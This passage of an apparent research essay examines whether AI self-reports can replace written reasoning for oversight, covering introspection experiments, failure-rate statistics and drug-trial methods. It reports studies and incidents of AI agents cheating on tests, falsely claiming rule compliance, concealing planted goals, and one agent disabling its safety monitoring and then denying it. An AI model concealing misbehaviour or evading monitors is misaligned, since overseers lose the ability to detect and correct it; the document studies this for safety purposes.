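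As a model learns to describe its routing, the routing changes, and answers recorded earlier become false. Geiping therefore took each correct answer from the same run that the model was learning from. Geiping also gave less weight to answers that a lookup table could supply from the word alone, since these would teach the model to guess from the text.

The main test model, which had 8 billion parameters, learned to answer most of the 12 kinds of question. It could answer them in free conversation, and could also answer questions about the routing behind its previous answer about routing. But it couldn't learn to report what share of the routing weight went to the top expert. When rounding differences decided between two nearly tied experts, it named one of the two, but its choice was effectively at chance. Models from three other families could also report on their routing, though some were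 less accurate.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) applies a similar idea to single neurons. The researchers fine-tuned language models to report how active a particular neuron was at a particular word. "Causal bypass" is their term for a model producing the right report without using the internal state it describes, a shortcut that Geiping also tried to prevent.

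This work shows that models can learn to report some internal facts accurately, which is the most encouraging result so far. But an overseer has little use for the number of an expert. The hope is that training a model on checkable questions will also make it more accurate on questions nobody can check, such as why it took an action. Geiping's results don't support this yet, because tests of honesty, truthfulness and faithfulness gave broadly the same results before and after the training.

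### Nobody has marked a report on silent reasoning

Each of these experiments concerns a single planted idea, a lasting preference, a mood or a fact about one token, and nearly all use ordinary transformers. No published study appears to have asked a latent-reasoning or looped model to describe its silent steps and then checked the description against what the model had computed.

A good score on single facts wouldn't show that a model can accurately report a long chain of steps. If a model reported each step correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get a whole 20-step chain right only about 12% of the time. It would also have to report the steps in the right order and say which ones affected the result, and none of the experiments tested either ability.

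SELR, introduced in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), is the closest attempt to make a model explain its silent reasoning. Like Coconut, it reasons by feeding its hidden state back as the next input. The researchers trained one model jointly, both to reach the right answer from its silent thoughts and to turn those thoughts back into written steps. While translating, the model sees the silent thoughts and an instruction but not the original question or image, which makes it harder to solve the problem again and present the new solution as an account of the old one.

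The written steps in training came from the dataset's worked solutions. The model learned to match explanations written by a person or another model, whether or not it had reasoned that way. It could in principle store such an explanation in its silent thoughts alongside whatever it used to get the answer. In the image tasks, the chain was also only three silent thoughts long. To show that an explanation described the model's actual reasoning, researchers would have to alter a silent thought and check that the explanation and the answer changed together.

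*Loop as a Bridge* (Chen, Liu and Shao, 2026) comes closest to testing whether looped models can report their silent reasoning. It repeated Lindsey's injection test on Ouro models running between one and eight loops, with 50 concepts and 64 trials for each. The models mainly identified concepts injected in the final loop. They mostly didn't report concepts injected in earlier loops, where silent reasoning would take place. This may be because they couldn't report them, or because later loops had erased them. Chen and colleagues call the work preliminary, and it covers only one family of small models. Because the concepts were injected, it also doesn't test whether a looped model can describe its own reasoning steps.

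Other researchers have read silent reasoning from the outside, which could supply the ground truth for a proper test. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) uses a separate decoder to turn silent thoughts into text. On about half of the questions, the text contained every intermediate result of the reference solution in the right order. When the researchers changed a question so that one intermediate value would differ, the decoded text usually showed the new value, and the answer followed the decoded reasoning far more often than in the comparison designs. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) works backwards from the answer, looking for each step of the reference solution among the ten words closest to each silent thought. As a control, it searches for solutions to unrelated problems in the same way.

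Reference solutions may be the wrong standard for grading a model's report of its reasoning. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied CODI, a latent chain-of-thought model, on arithmetic problems where each step needs the result of the one before. On three-step problems, CODI formed both intermediate results. On problems with four or more steps, only the last intermediate result appeared in its computation, even with 31 steps. If CODI were asked how it solved a 31-step problem and listed every textbook step, grading against the reference solution would give it full marks for steps it may never have taken.

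*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) examined eight looped models loop by loop. In six, 76% to 89% of the words in an answer had settled by the end of the first loop. Huginn, the eight-layer model from Geiping's earlier work, settled more gradually and needed 8 to 11 of its 16 loops to settle 90%. For many words, then, the later loops made no difference to the choice, and a thoughtful-sounding report of several rounds of reconsideration would be wrong.

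Settling on a word is different from settling on a judgement. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* reports that when Ouro was given pairs of ambiguous questions from the website Quora, its answer after two loops matched its answer after four only 36% of the time. As a first test, researchers could ask the model in such cases whether and when it had changed its answer between loops, then compare its reply with the recorded states. This would be a small extension of Geiping's question about the layer at which a prediction settles.

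Models may well contain the information they would need to report accurately on their own processing. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used probes on the loops of looped language models to predict whether their reasoning would be correct. But its author says of this information that "nothing here shows that the model accesses it".

### The results compared

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because each experiment tested something different. They also show no clear improvement with size or ability. Lindsey's best results came from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in that study, but among the other Claude models, the more capable ones did not reliably do better. Martorell and Bianchi found no improvement across models from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

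| Experiment | What the model reported | Success rate | False alarms | Source of ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | A planted idea and its topic | About 20% | 0 in 100 trials | Planted concept |
| Macar and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | Whether there was a planted idea | 10.8%; 63.8% with refusal removed | 0%; 7.3% | Planted concept |
| Zou and colleagues, three models | Which of ten positions had changed | 44% to 66% | 11% to 37% | Planted concept at a known position |
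| Singh and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B | Whether a thought came from an injection, the prompt or neither | Near chance | Often took prompts for injections | Known type of manipulation |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen 32B | Whether there had been a planted idea earlier | 0.3%; 39.9% with an explanatory document | 0.2%; 0.8% | Planted concept, removed before the question |
| Plunkett and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Weights behind choices | Correlations of .54 and .50; .74 and .75 after training | Not applicable | Weights estimated from the models' choices |
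| Martorell and Bianchi, eight models | Mood-like states, from 0 to 9 | 2.0% of variation explained before the question, 13.6% after, where there was a clear link | Not applicable | Probes |
| Geiping, mainly an 8-billion-parameter model | Routing, predictions and uncertainty | Learned most kinds of question, but not routing shares | Not applicable | Record of the model's own computation |
| Chen and colleagues, Ouro | A planted idea in a looped model | Named mainly when planted in the final loop | Subtracted from the detection score | Planted concept in a known loop |
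| No published test | A model's own silent reasoning steps | Unknown | Unknown | None yet |

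## How often could self-reports fail, and how many tests would show it?

The failure rate that overseers can accept depends on how many runs they oversee and how often the model misbehaves. Suppose, as an illustration, that a company's agents complete a million runs a day and misbehave in 1 of every 10,000, or 100 runs a day. Overseers would miss 10 of these a day (3,650 a year) if self-reports revealed 90% of them, and 40 a day (14,600 a year) if self-reports revealed 60%.

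False alarms cause a different problem. If 1% of innocent runs produce a report that looks like an admission, overseers get about 10,000 false flags a day. Even with 90% recall, only 90 flags are real, fewer than 1 in 100. At ten minutes per flag, checking them all would take about 1,700 hours, or a day's work for more than 200 people. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000 innocent runs.

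OpenAI's monitorability score doesn't show this problem because Guan and colleagues designed it not to depend on how often a model misbehaves. In this example, the score is 0.89 whether the model misbehaves in half of its runs or in 1 out of 10,000. An overseer who has to act on the flags also needs to know what share of them are real, and that depends heavily on how often the model misbehaves.

A second, more expensive check can reduce the flags to a manageable number. If it dismissed 99% of the false flags and kept 95% of the real ones, about 100 false and 86 real flags would remain each day. It would not catch the 10 cases that the reports missed.

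### How many misses can a developer tolerate?

A developer can work out a tolerable miss rate from four quantities:

tolerable miss rate = harm accepted per day ÷ (misbehaving runs per day × share of missed cases that other safeguards also miss × harm per case that gets through)

Suppose there are 100 misbehaving runs a day, other safeguards stop 80% of the cases that self-reports miss, each case that gets through costs $1,000, and the developer will accept $2,000 of harm a day. The tolerable miss rate is 2,000 ÷ (100 × 0.2 × 1,000), or 10%, so 90% recall is just enough. The tolerable rate falls to 1% if each case costs $10,000, to 3.3% if a new version of the model misbehaves three times as often, and to 4% if the other safeguards stop only half of the missed cases.

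The base rate of misbehaviour is hard to know because a developer mostly learns about the cases it catches. If it confirms 60 cases a day, its monitoring might be catching 90% of 67 cases or 30% of 200. A developer that overestimates the share it catches will therefore underestimate how often its model misbehaves, and both errors make the situation look safer than it is.

Averages are also a poor guide when one missed case could do irreversible damage. A developer might accept 10 missed cases of cheating on coding tests every day but not one successful escape in ten years. The developer would need a separate miss rate for each kind of misbehaviour, and separate tests to establish them.

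### When safeguards miss the same cases

Multiplying the miss rates of two safeguards gives their combined miss rate only if their failures are independent. In that case, if self-reports miss 10% of cases and a monitor that reads only actions misses 20%, the two together would miss 2%, or 2 of the 100 daily cases.

Suppose instead that 80 of the 100 cases are easy to detect and 20 are hard. Self-reports miss 2 of the easy cases and 8 of the hard ones, while the action monitor misses 4 of the easy cases and 16 of the hard ones. The overall miss rates are still 10% and 20%. But even if the safeguards fail independently within each group, about 6.5 cases a day will get past both, more than three times the 2 we get by multiplying the overall rates. A model that was deliberately hiding something could increase the overlap further.

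Engineers met this problem when they tried to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) consider three versions that vote on each output, so the system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same execution. Suppose each version fails once in a million executions and the system runs once per second. If the failures are independent, the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If they are not, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

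Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of them, but versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, is that some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails on an input, another is therefore more likely to fail on it too, even if the two teams never spoke.

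Testing the safeguards together may not reveal that their failures overlap. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test of the system would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who assumed the versions failed independently would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of about a thousand.

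A developer that relies on other safeguards to catch what self-reports miss should therefore measure how many of those misses the safeguards catch. If self-reports miss 10% of misbehaving runs, the developer needs about 1,000 such runs to collect 100 misses for testing the other safeguards.

### Borrowing a method from drug trials

Littlewood and Strigini discuss a case much like the switch to self-reports, in which a plant replaces its alarm system. The effect on safety depends on missed alarms, false alarms, how the system presents its warnings and how well the operators know it. They conclude that the risk is fairly easy to assess only if the new system behaves almost exactly like the old one. Self-reports differ too much from written reasoning to meet that condition, so a developer would have to show by experiment that the switch loses little safety.

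Medical regulators have rules for a similar experiment, called a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is worse than an established one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), has researchers start from the assumption that the new drug is unacceptably worse and collect enough evidence to reject it. Finding no significant difference between the drugs isn't enough, because the trial may have been too small to detect one.

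The FDA distinguishes two margins for how much less effective a new drug can be than an established one. The larger margin is the established drug's whole benefit over a placebo, because a new drug that might have lost all of that benefit may not work at all. The smaller margin is the largest loss that doctors would accept. For example, earlier trials had shown that the heart-attack drug streptokinase reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points, and by at least 2.1 points after allowing for chance. The FDA decided that a newer drug, reteplase, could lose no more than half of the 2.1 points, so its trial had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase. The trial did so, and reteplase went on sale.

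In AI oversight, the equivalent of a placebo is a monitor that sees only the model's actions. Suppose this monitor catches 60% of misbehaviour, and adding written reasoning raises that to 90%, a gain of 30 percentage points. If adding self-reports instead raised it only to 62%, replacing written reasoning with them would lose 28 of those 30 points, although 62% might look respectable by itself.

Preserving half the benefit, as is common in heart trials, would allow recall to fall to 75%, with 25 missed cases a day instead of 10. The EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European Union's medicines regulator, warns against justifying a margin this way without considering what the loss would mean for patients. Even if the established treatment has a large effect, a large loss may still be unacceptable. A developer should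 likewise base the margin on the harm from extra missed cases.

Percentage points can also make a loss look smaller than it is. A fall in recall from 90% to 85% means 50% more misses, and a fall from 99% to 94% means six times as many. The FDA discusses a related choice between absolute and relative measures, and a developer should state its margin in both.

The EMA's draft rules out two shortcuts that would tempt AI developers. If excluding a meaningful loss would take an impractically large trial, researchers should say so rather than widen the margin. They also shouldn't widen the margin when planning a trial because they expect the new treatment to have other benefits. They can weigh those benefits once they have demonstrated them. For latent reasoning, this would mean setting the margin without regard to expected savings in time and money, then deciding openly whether the proven savings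 justify the measured loss.

### How many misbehaving runs does the comparison need?

Let *p*₁ be the recall with written reasoning, *p*₂ the recall with self-reports, and *d* the margin. The number of misbehaving runs needed in each arm of the trial is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ [*d* − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)]²

The 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly accepting self-reports to 2.5% if the true loss is as large as the margin. Medical regulators normally use this limit. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of succeeding if the assumed recall figures are correct. If both methods truly catch 90% and the margin is five points, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.18 ÷ 0.0025, or about 565 misbehaving runs per arm. Raising the chance of success to 90% requires about 757 per arm.

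| Margin | Runs per arm if both methods catch 90% | Runs per arm if self-reports catch 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 141 | 240 |
| 5 points | 565 | 1,706 |
| 2 points | 3,532 | No number is enough, since the loss equals the margin |

If self-reports are slightly worse than written reasoning, a trial has to be about three times as large to show that they are within five points as it would if the two were equal. A developer that expects a small drop should plan for the larger trial, because one sized on the assumption of equality would probably fail.

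If misbehaviour occurred in 1 in 10,000 ordinary runs, each arm would need 5.65 million runs to produce 565 cases, and someone would have to find those cases without relying on either method under test. In practice, testers have to create situations where misbehaviour is common and they know when it has happened. Guan and colleagues expect this to become harder as models behave better. They hope that tests of harmless facts, such as which theorem a model used, will still give some indication of how well monitors would detect misbehaviour, and they found some support for this in current models. This may not hold for self-reports, because a model could describe its mathematics accurately and still not report that it had cheated.

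The trial also needs a margin for false alarms. Otherwise, a developer could raise recall by treating every vague report as an admission. In the million-run example, raising the false-alarm rate by half a percentage point would add about 5,000 flags a day. If the true false-alarm rate is 1% for both methods, ruling out an increase of 0.1 percentage points takes about 155,000 innocent runs per arm, which the company in the example produces in less than four hours.

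Careless testing is especially dangerous in a trial meant to show that one treatment is not much worse than another. Mistakes tend to shrink the measured difference between the treatments. That can make this kind of trial succeed, as both the FDA and the EMA warn, whereas it tends to make a trial fail if the aim is to show that one treatment is better. Suppose a fifth of the runs labelled as misbehaviour are actually innocent, and both methods correctly flag almost none of them. A true loss of 6 points would then appear as 4.8, just inside a five-point margin.

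Regulators also ask whether a trial could have detected a difference at all. If every patient would have recovered anyway, any two drugs would look equally good. Similarly, if a monitor could catch every case from the actions alone, self-reports would look as good as written reasoning even if they were blank. The EMA considers a three-arm trial that includes a placebo the best design scientifically, but it is often unethical because some patients go without an effective treatment. AI developers don't face this problem because they can hide the text from the monitor and score the same runs again, so every comparison should include an actions-only arm.

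### A comparator that is getting worse

A non-inferiority trial assumes that the established treatment still works as well as it did in the trials that proved its value. Regulators call this the constancy assumption. In its draft, the EMA warns that a margin may no longer be appropriate if the established treatment performs differently than researchers assumed when they set the margin. The assumption already fails for written reasoning, which revealed less in Astra than in earlier models.

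Suppose overseers caught 90% of misbehaviour from written reasoning in 2025, but catch only 75% by the time a developer wants to replace it. If the test allows a five-point loss from the current figure, self-reports could pass while catching only 70%. With 100 cases a day, overseers would then miss 30, compared with 10 in 2025. If the developer later compared a new design with those self-reports and allowed another five-point loss, the share caught could fall to 65%.

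Medical statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated series of drug trials and found that bio-creep was rare except when the constancy assumption failed. That assumption fails for written reasoning in 2026, so AI developers have more reason to worry about bio-creep than drug companies usually do.

The remedy is to compare self-reports with a fixed past standard. A developer might require recall of at least 85%, five points below the 90% that written reasoning achieved in 2025, at the same false-alarm rate and on the same kind of task. That minimum would stay the same even if written reasoning's recall changed in later models.

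Requiring 85% would stop self-reports that catch 80% from replacing written reasoning that catches 75%. The developer could still use both, because a model that writes out its reasoning can also answer questions about it. If neither method reaches the minimum, the developer needs other safeguards or a less dangerous use for the model, and shouldn't lower the standard because its models have become harder to read.

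To keep the standard fixed, developers should save the 2025 transcripts and have each new monitor score them again. Otherwise, a better monitor could hide a loss of information in the self-reports. New tasks may also be easier or harder than old ones. Developers can measure the difference by running the older model on the new tasks, provided it can do them. For tasks beyond its abilities, they would have to rely on a minimum score based on the harm that a miss could cause.

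### What a clean record supports

For the most serious kinds of misbehaviour, a developer may want evidence that self-reports almost never fail. If each report has a probability *p* of failing to reveal a case of misbehaviour, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model with a 1% failure rate would pass all of 300 tests about 5% of the time. After 300 tests without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%.

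If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 3,000 tests without a failure support an upper bound of 0.1%, and 30,000 support 0.01%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.74/*n*, so a developer would then need about 474 tests instead of 300 to support a bound of 1%.

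Only tests in which the model had something to disclose count towards this total. If a model behaves well in 3,000 runs and correctly reports that it did nothing wrong, the result is evidence of a low false-alarm rate but does not show how often the model would reveal misbehaviour. The rule also applies only to a record with no failures, and current models are far from that, since they missed most of the planted ideas in most experiments so far.

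Littlewood and Strigini show that a clean record guarantees little about future reliability. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and then watches it run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%. In the same way, a model that had correctly disclosed 3,000 cases in testing would have about an even chance of correctly disclosing the next 3,000, which is one month of use at 100 cases a day.

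### Where testing runs out

At the time, critical systems on civil aircraft had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the same calculation, an observer with no prior opinion would need to see a program run perfectly for a billion hours before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion. Strong evidence from other sources could reduce the hours needed, but the program's own record contributes very little. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the required time without failure is a thousand times the length of the test, and the observer essentially has to believe the program is that reliable before testing starts.

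Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion using conventional statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). For a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, they calculated that testing a single copy would take, on average, over 1.1 million years to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

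They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. Testing a system that handles one input a month would take only 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. Self-reports partly fit this description. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and an overseer might need a reliable report on a dangerous action only a few times a day. A developer might be able to afford three million tests, enough to support a failure rate of one in a million, if computing were the only cost.

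Most of the effort goes into checking whether each report was true. If checking a report against the model's internals takes four hours of skilled work, 3,000 tests take 12,000 hours, or about six years for one person. Automated judges would reduce this work, but they make mistakes. If a judge misses half of all failures at random, 300 tests with no detected failures support an upper limit of 2% on the failure rate instead of 1%. If it always misses one kind of omission, running more tests won't reveal it.

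In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini describe the same change in ordinary software. Cheap computers had made it possible to simulate very extensive testing, so the main doubts were now whether the test set-up was realistic and classified the results correctly. They also explain that the limit on what testing can prove depends on the system and the evidence available about it, and that some readers had wrongly credited them with a fixed limit, such as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

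Other industries have avoided needing extreme reliability from any one piece of software. Draft guidance for British nuclear plants, which Littlewood and Strigini cited in 1993, didn't let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed to be safer than that had to have separate protection. A developer could likewise set a fixed limit on how reliable it assumes self-reports are, however good their record, and restrict what the model can do until the remaining safeguards provide the rest of the safety required.

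### Repeated tests, easy tasks and old versions

These calculations assume that the tests are independent, and AI tests often aren't. Suppose a developer writes 30 scenarios and has a language model reword each one 100 times. If the model reports honestly in one version of a scenario, it will probably do so in the others. In the extreme case where all 100 versions always give the same result, the 3,000 tests count as only 30, and a clean record supports an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate, not 0.1%. Even a correlation of 0.1 between versions of the same scenario would reduce the 3,000 tests to the equivalent of about 275. Developers should report how many distinct situations they tested as well as the total number of runs.

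The tests also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to use tests in one setting to predict its reliability in a new one. Suppose self-reports fail on 0.1% of short tasks and 20% of long ones. If 5% of the test tasks are long, the measured failure rate is about 1%. If half of the tasks in real use are long, the actual rate is about 10%. The tests need to match the mix of tasks on which the model misbehaves. That mix may be very different from the model's ordinary workload, and the developer may not know it.

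An earlier version's record is weaker evidence about the current model. Littlewood and Strigini accept arguments from past products only when the old and new ones are very similar, and they note that nobody has a convincing way to measure similarity between programs. Language models have the same problem, because training for another purpose can change how accurately a model reports on itself.

Suppose an earlier version passed 3,000 tests and the new one has passed 300. If the old tests count fully, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.09%. If they don't count at all, the bound is 1%. Counting each old test as a tenth of a new one gives 0.5%, but there is no principled reason to choose a tenth over a half or a hundredth. The safe course is to calculate the bound only from tests of the current version and use the older results to decide where to look for failures.

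A good record across several versions also gives only limited assurance about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how far to trust a development method that has succeeded every time so far. If we start with no opinion about how often the method succeeds, the chance that it succeeds again after *n* successes is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). So if five versions in a row have met the standard for self-reports, the next one still has about a 1 in 7 chance of failing. This calculation assumes that all versions are equally likely to succeed, which is optimistic if each new model reasons more silently than the last.

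Fixing a failure creates a new version too. If a model conceals something in one test and the developer trains it to disclose such things, the fix may introduce a different fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. The model may also have learned to pass that test, so the developer would need new tests not used in the training.

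The time between versions limits how much evidence a developer can collect from real use. If a version stays in service for 60 days and misbehaves 100 times a day, it produces 6,000 cases. Even if overseers independently identified every case and the self-reports revealed them all, the record would support only the claim that self-reports miss no more than 0.05% of cases, and the developer wouldn't have the full record until the day it replaced the model.

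## Would a good record hold when the model has a reason to mislead?

A failure rate measured in testing applies to real use only if the model's reports fail for the same reasons in both. If they fail at random, more tests will give a better estimate. But a model with an aim its overseers would forbid has the most to lose from honesty in the cases they most need to know about, so it may mislead them in those cases and answer everything else correctly.

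### Why the failures may not be random

A model's self-report is one of its outputs, so the goals behind its other actions can shape the report too. If the model has misbehaved in pursuit of a goal, an honest report usually threatens that goal, because the developer will undo the action and perhaps retrain the model. A capable model could work this out and mislead its overseers only when it had something to hide, telling the truth the rest of the time because that earns trust without threatening its goal. Harmless questions would not detect this, because the model has nothing to hide when it answers them.

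Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model conceals misbehaviour in this way. The model correctly answers 9,900 of 10,000 harmless questions about its reasoning. A concealing model would score 99% just as an honest one would, so the chance is still 10%, and a million more such questions wouldn't change it. Now suppose the developer sets up a case where the model has something to hide. An honest model would confess 95% of the time, and a concealing one 20%. A single confession would then lower the chance of concealment from 10% to about 2.3%.

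The argument could fail because today's models may have no goals that last beyond a task, or may be unable to tell which truths would harm their interests. Honesty may also be a general habit rather than a choice the model makes case by case. Accuracy on harmless questions is good evidence about questions where the model has a reason to mislead only if the same internal process produces both kinds of report and keeps working when the model has a conflicting goal. Researchers can test this by looking at what models report after doing something wrong.

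### Reports after breaking a rule

In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026) gave 44 model versions small programming tasks in which one automatic test contradicted the written instructions. In one task, the program had to recognise palindromes, but the faulty test passed only if the program rejected "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". An agent could pass every test only by breaking the rules, and agents did so in 64% of runs. Agents told the user about the contradiction in about 83% of final reports after honest runs, compared with about 51% after cheating.

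The gap fits the argument, but motive isn't the only possible explanation. An honest agent has a failing test to explain to the user, which a cheating agent doesn't because its code passes every test. The figures also combine very different models. GPT-5 cheated in every run and, according to a keyword search of its reports, never mentioned the contradiction. Kimi K3 cheated in 95% of runs and mentioned it in 67%. An agent can also mention a faulty test without admitting that it wrote code to get around it, so even the 51% probably overstates how often agents admitted cheating.

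*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on office work that they could finish only by breaking a company rule. Another model read a sample of 178 violations along with the agents' final reports. In 60 cases, the agent falsely reported that it had complied. One agent listed a public status update as a draft awaiting approval after sending it to more than 6,000 subscribers. In another 49 cases, the agent described what it had done without calling it a violation. Agents disclosed the violation in only 67 cases.

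The models that broke rules most often were also the least likely to disclose their violations. The six worst disclosed 24 of their 119 violations in the sample (20%), while the other six disclosed 43 of 59 (73%). A developer that tests self-reports on a well-behaved model may therefore learn little about how a badly behaved one would report. The agents' written reasoning was more informative about whether they knew the rules. In 87 of 98 violations of rules from an internal document, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it.

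An OpenAI agent also made a false denial during real work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that an agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's link to OpenAI's safety monitoring, then told the user that it hadn't. OpenAI discovered this on 6 October. It suggested that the behaviour might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, but said it didn't yet have a "satisfying explanation". According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), the incident happened during internal coding work, and OpenAI didn't consider it one of its most severe incidents.

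It's unclear whether the agent lied or lost track of its own changes. Either way, anyone who relied on its answer would have believed the monitor was still in place. This denial was fairly easy to disprove because the link was missing from the code. A false statement about why the agent had removed the link would have been much harder to catch. OpenAI reported that the agent had considered whether to keep the safeguard, which it presumably learned from the agent's written reasoning.

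### Training a habit of honesty

If a model stays silent because it would be penalised for confessing, a developer can try to remove the penalty. OpenAI tried this in its work on "confessions", published in December 2025. After its main answer, the model writes a separate account of whether it behaved properly, and its reward for that account depends only on honesty. A model that cheats on a coding task and admits it keeps whatever reward it earned for the task, so it gains nothing by denying it. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which proposes a related method, describes OpenAI's models as rarely failing to confess misbehaviour.

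That rate depends on what the graders could recognise. If a grader doesn't know that a model has misbehaved, it will reward a false denial as honest, and the model may learn to confess only what others are likely to find out. Graders would recognise less without written reasoning to consult. Confessing also carries no penalty during training, but in real use it may lead the developer to undo the model's work or retrain it, so a model that cared about the outcome would still have a reason to lie.

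Training a model to confess also changes the parameters it uses for ordinary work, which could in theory make it worse at that work. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by confining the honest reporting to an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that stays off until the main answer is complete.

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) provides the best evidence that honesty about trivial things can carry over to serious ones. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer and admitted it when asked. They then gave the model long tasks with a second aim, such as booking flights only with one airline despite its much higher prices, and told it to keep that aim secret.

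GPT-4.1 never admitted to the secret aim before the training, but it did so almost every time afterward. The trained model made false confessions in no more than 1% of the runs that had no secret aim. When it had one, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. When the researchers supplied an innocent cover story, it disclosed just as much in three of the four tasks.

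This result is striking because the training examples didn't mention secret aims. But the model could still read its aim in its instructions during questioning, and its only reason to hide the aim was another instruction there. A model that had acquired an aim during training would have no such text to consult, and it might hide the aim in order to achieve it. The training also left the model just as likely to carry out its secret aim, so more frequent confessions aren't evidence of better behaviour.

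Later training can also make a model less honest. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that often admitted when it had failed at an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained it further in 20 separate runs with different random choices, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In another set of runs, which differed only in how the computer grouped its calculations and so slightly in rounding, the share still ranged from 19% to 85%.

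These models stopped admitting failure without needing a motive, because training had left that behaviour loosely controlled. Feng and colleagues saw the same thing with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question". When training didn't determine when to use the phrase, the final models used it between 0% and 90% of the time. But 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly when a marker in the prompt showed when to use it. Developers can probably make honest reporting more dependable by training for it explicitly and continuing to do so.

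### Models with planted secrets

Researchers can get closer to the case where a model has a reason to mislead by training a behaviour into it, so that it has no instruction to read back. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. Many of the models readily confessed when asked. The researchers considered this unrealistic, so they trained the models not to confess. The models then rarely confessed but still showed the behaviours, so a model's record of confessing can change sharply without any improvement in how it behaves.

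The models could still describe the behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on several hundred other models with known planted behaviours, so that each model would describe its own. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models described their hidden behaviour correctly at least some of the time. An automated investigator that used the adapter and had ten guesses per model identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts. That is barely better than the 58% that Sheshadri and colleagues report for a tool that gets models to continue pieces of raw text.

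The adapter also produced many false confessions. On two models that deliberately did badly on tests, 33% of its reports mentioned this or something similar, but so did 16% of its reports on models that misbehaved in other ways. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a comparison model with no planted behaviour that confessed in convincing detail to goals nobody had given it. Across the paper's 14 planted behaviours, confession rates varied greatly with the behaviour and the wording of the question. A developer would need to check confessions as well as denials.

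A model's reports about itself may be true and still leave out the most important fact. Shenoy and colleagues tested a model whose training had given it 52 habits, all serving a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the system that scored its answers. The model reported 16 of the habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never reported the goal. An overseer might take the 16 reports as a sign of unusual openness and stop investigating.

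A model's denial isn't always a lie, because the model may have learned to give certain answers without knowing why. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reviewed seven groups of models with planted behaviours and found little evidence that the models believed what they were supposedly hiding. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore trained 13 models that reason about their secret in writing and deny it in their answers. One believed that its user was a woman. When asked about this, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew but should deny it, then told the user it had no information.

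They also built a detector that reads the model's internal numbers as it answers yes or no to whether it lied. The detector's balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it clears, was 0.81 on models instructed to lie and 0.65 on the models trained to lie. Guessing would score 0.5. Two other detectors that didn't use written reasoning fell from 0.85 to 0.52 and 0.50.

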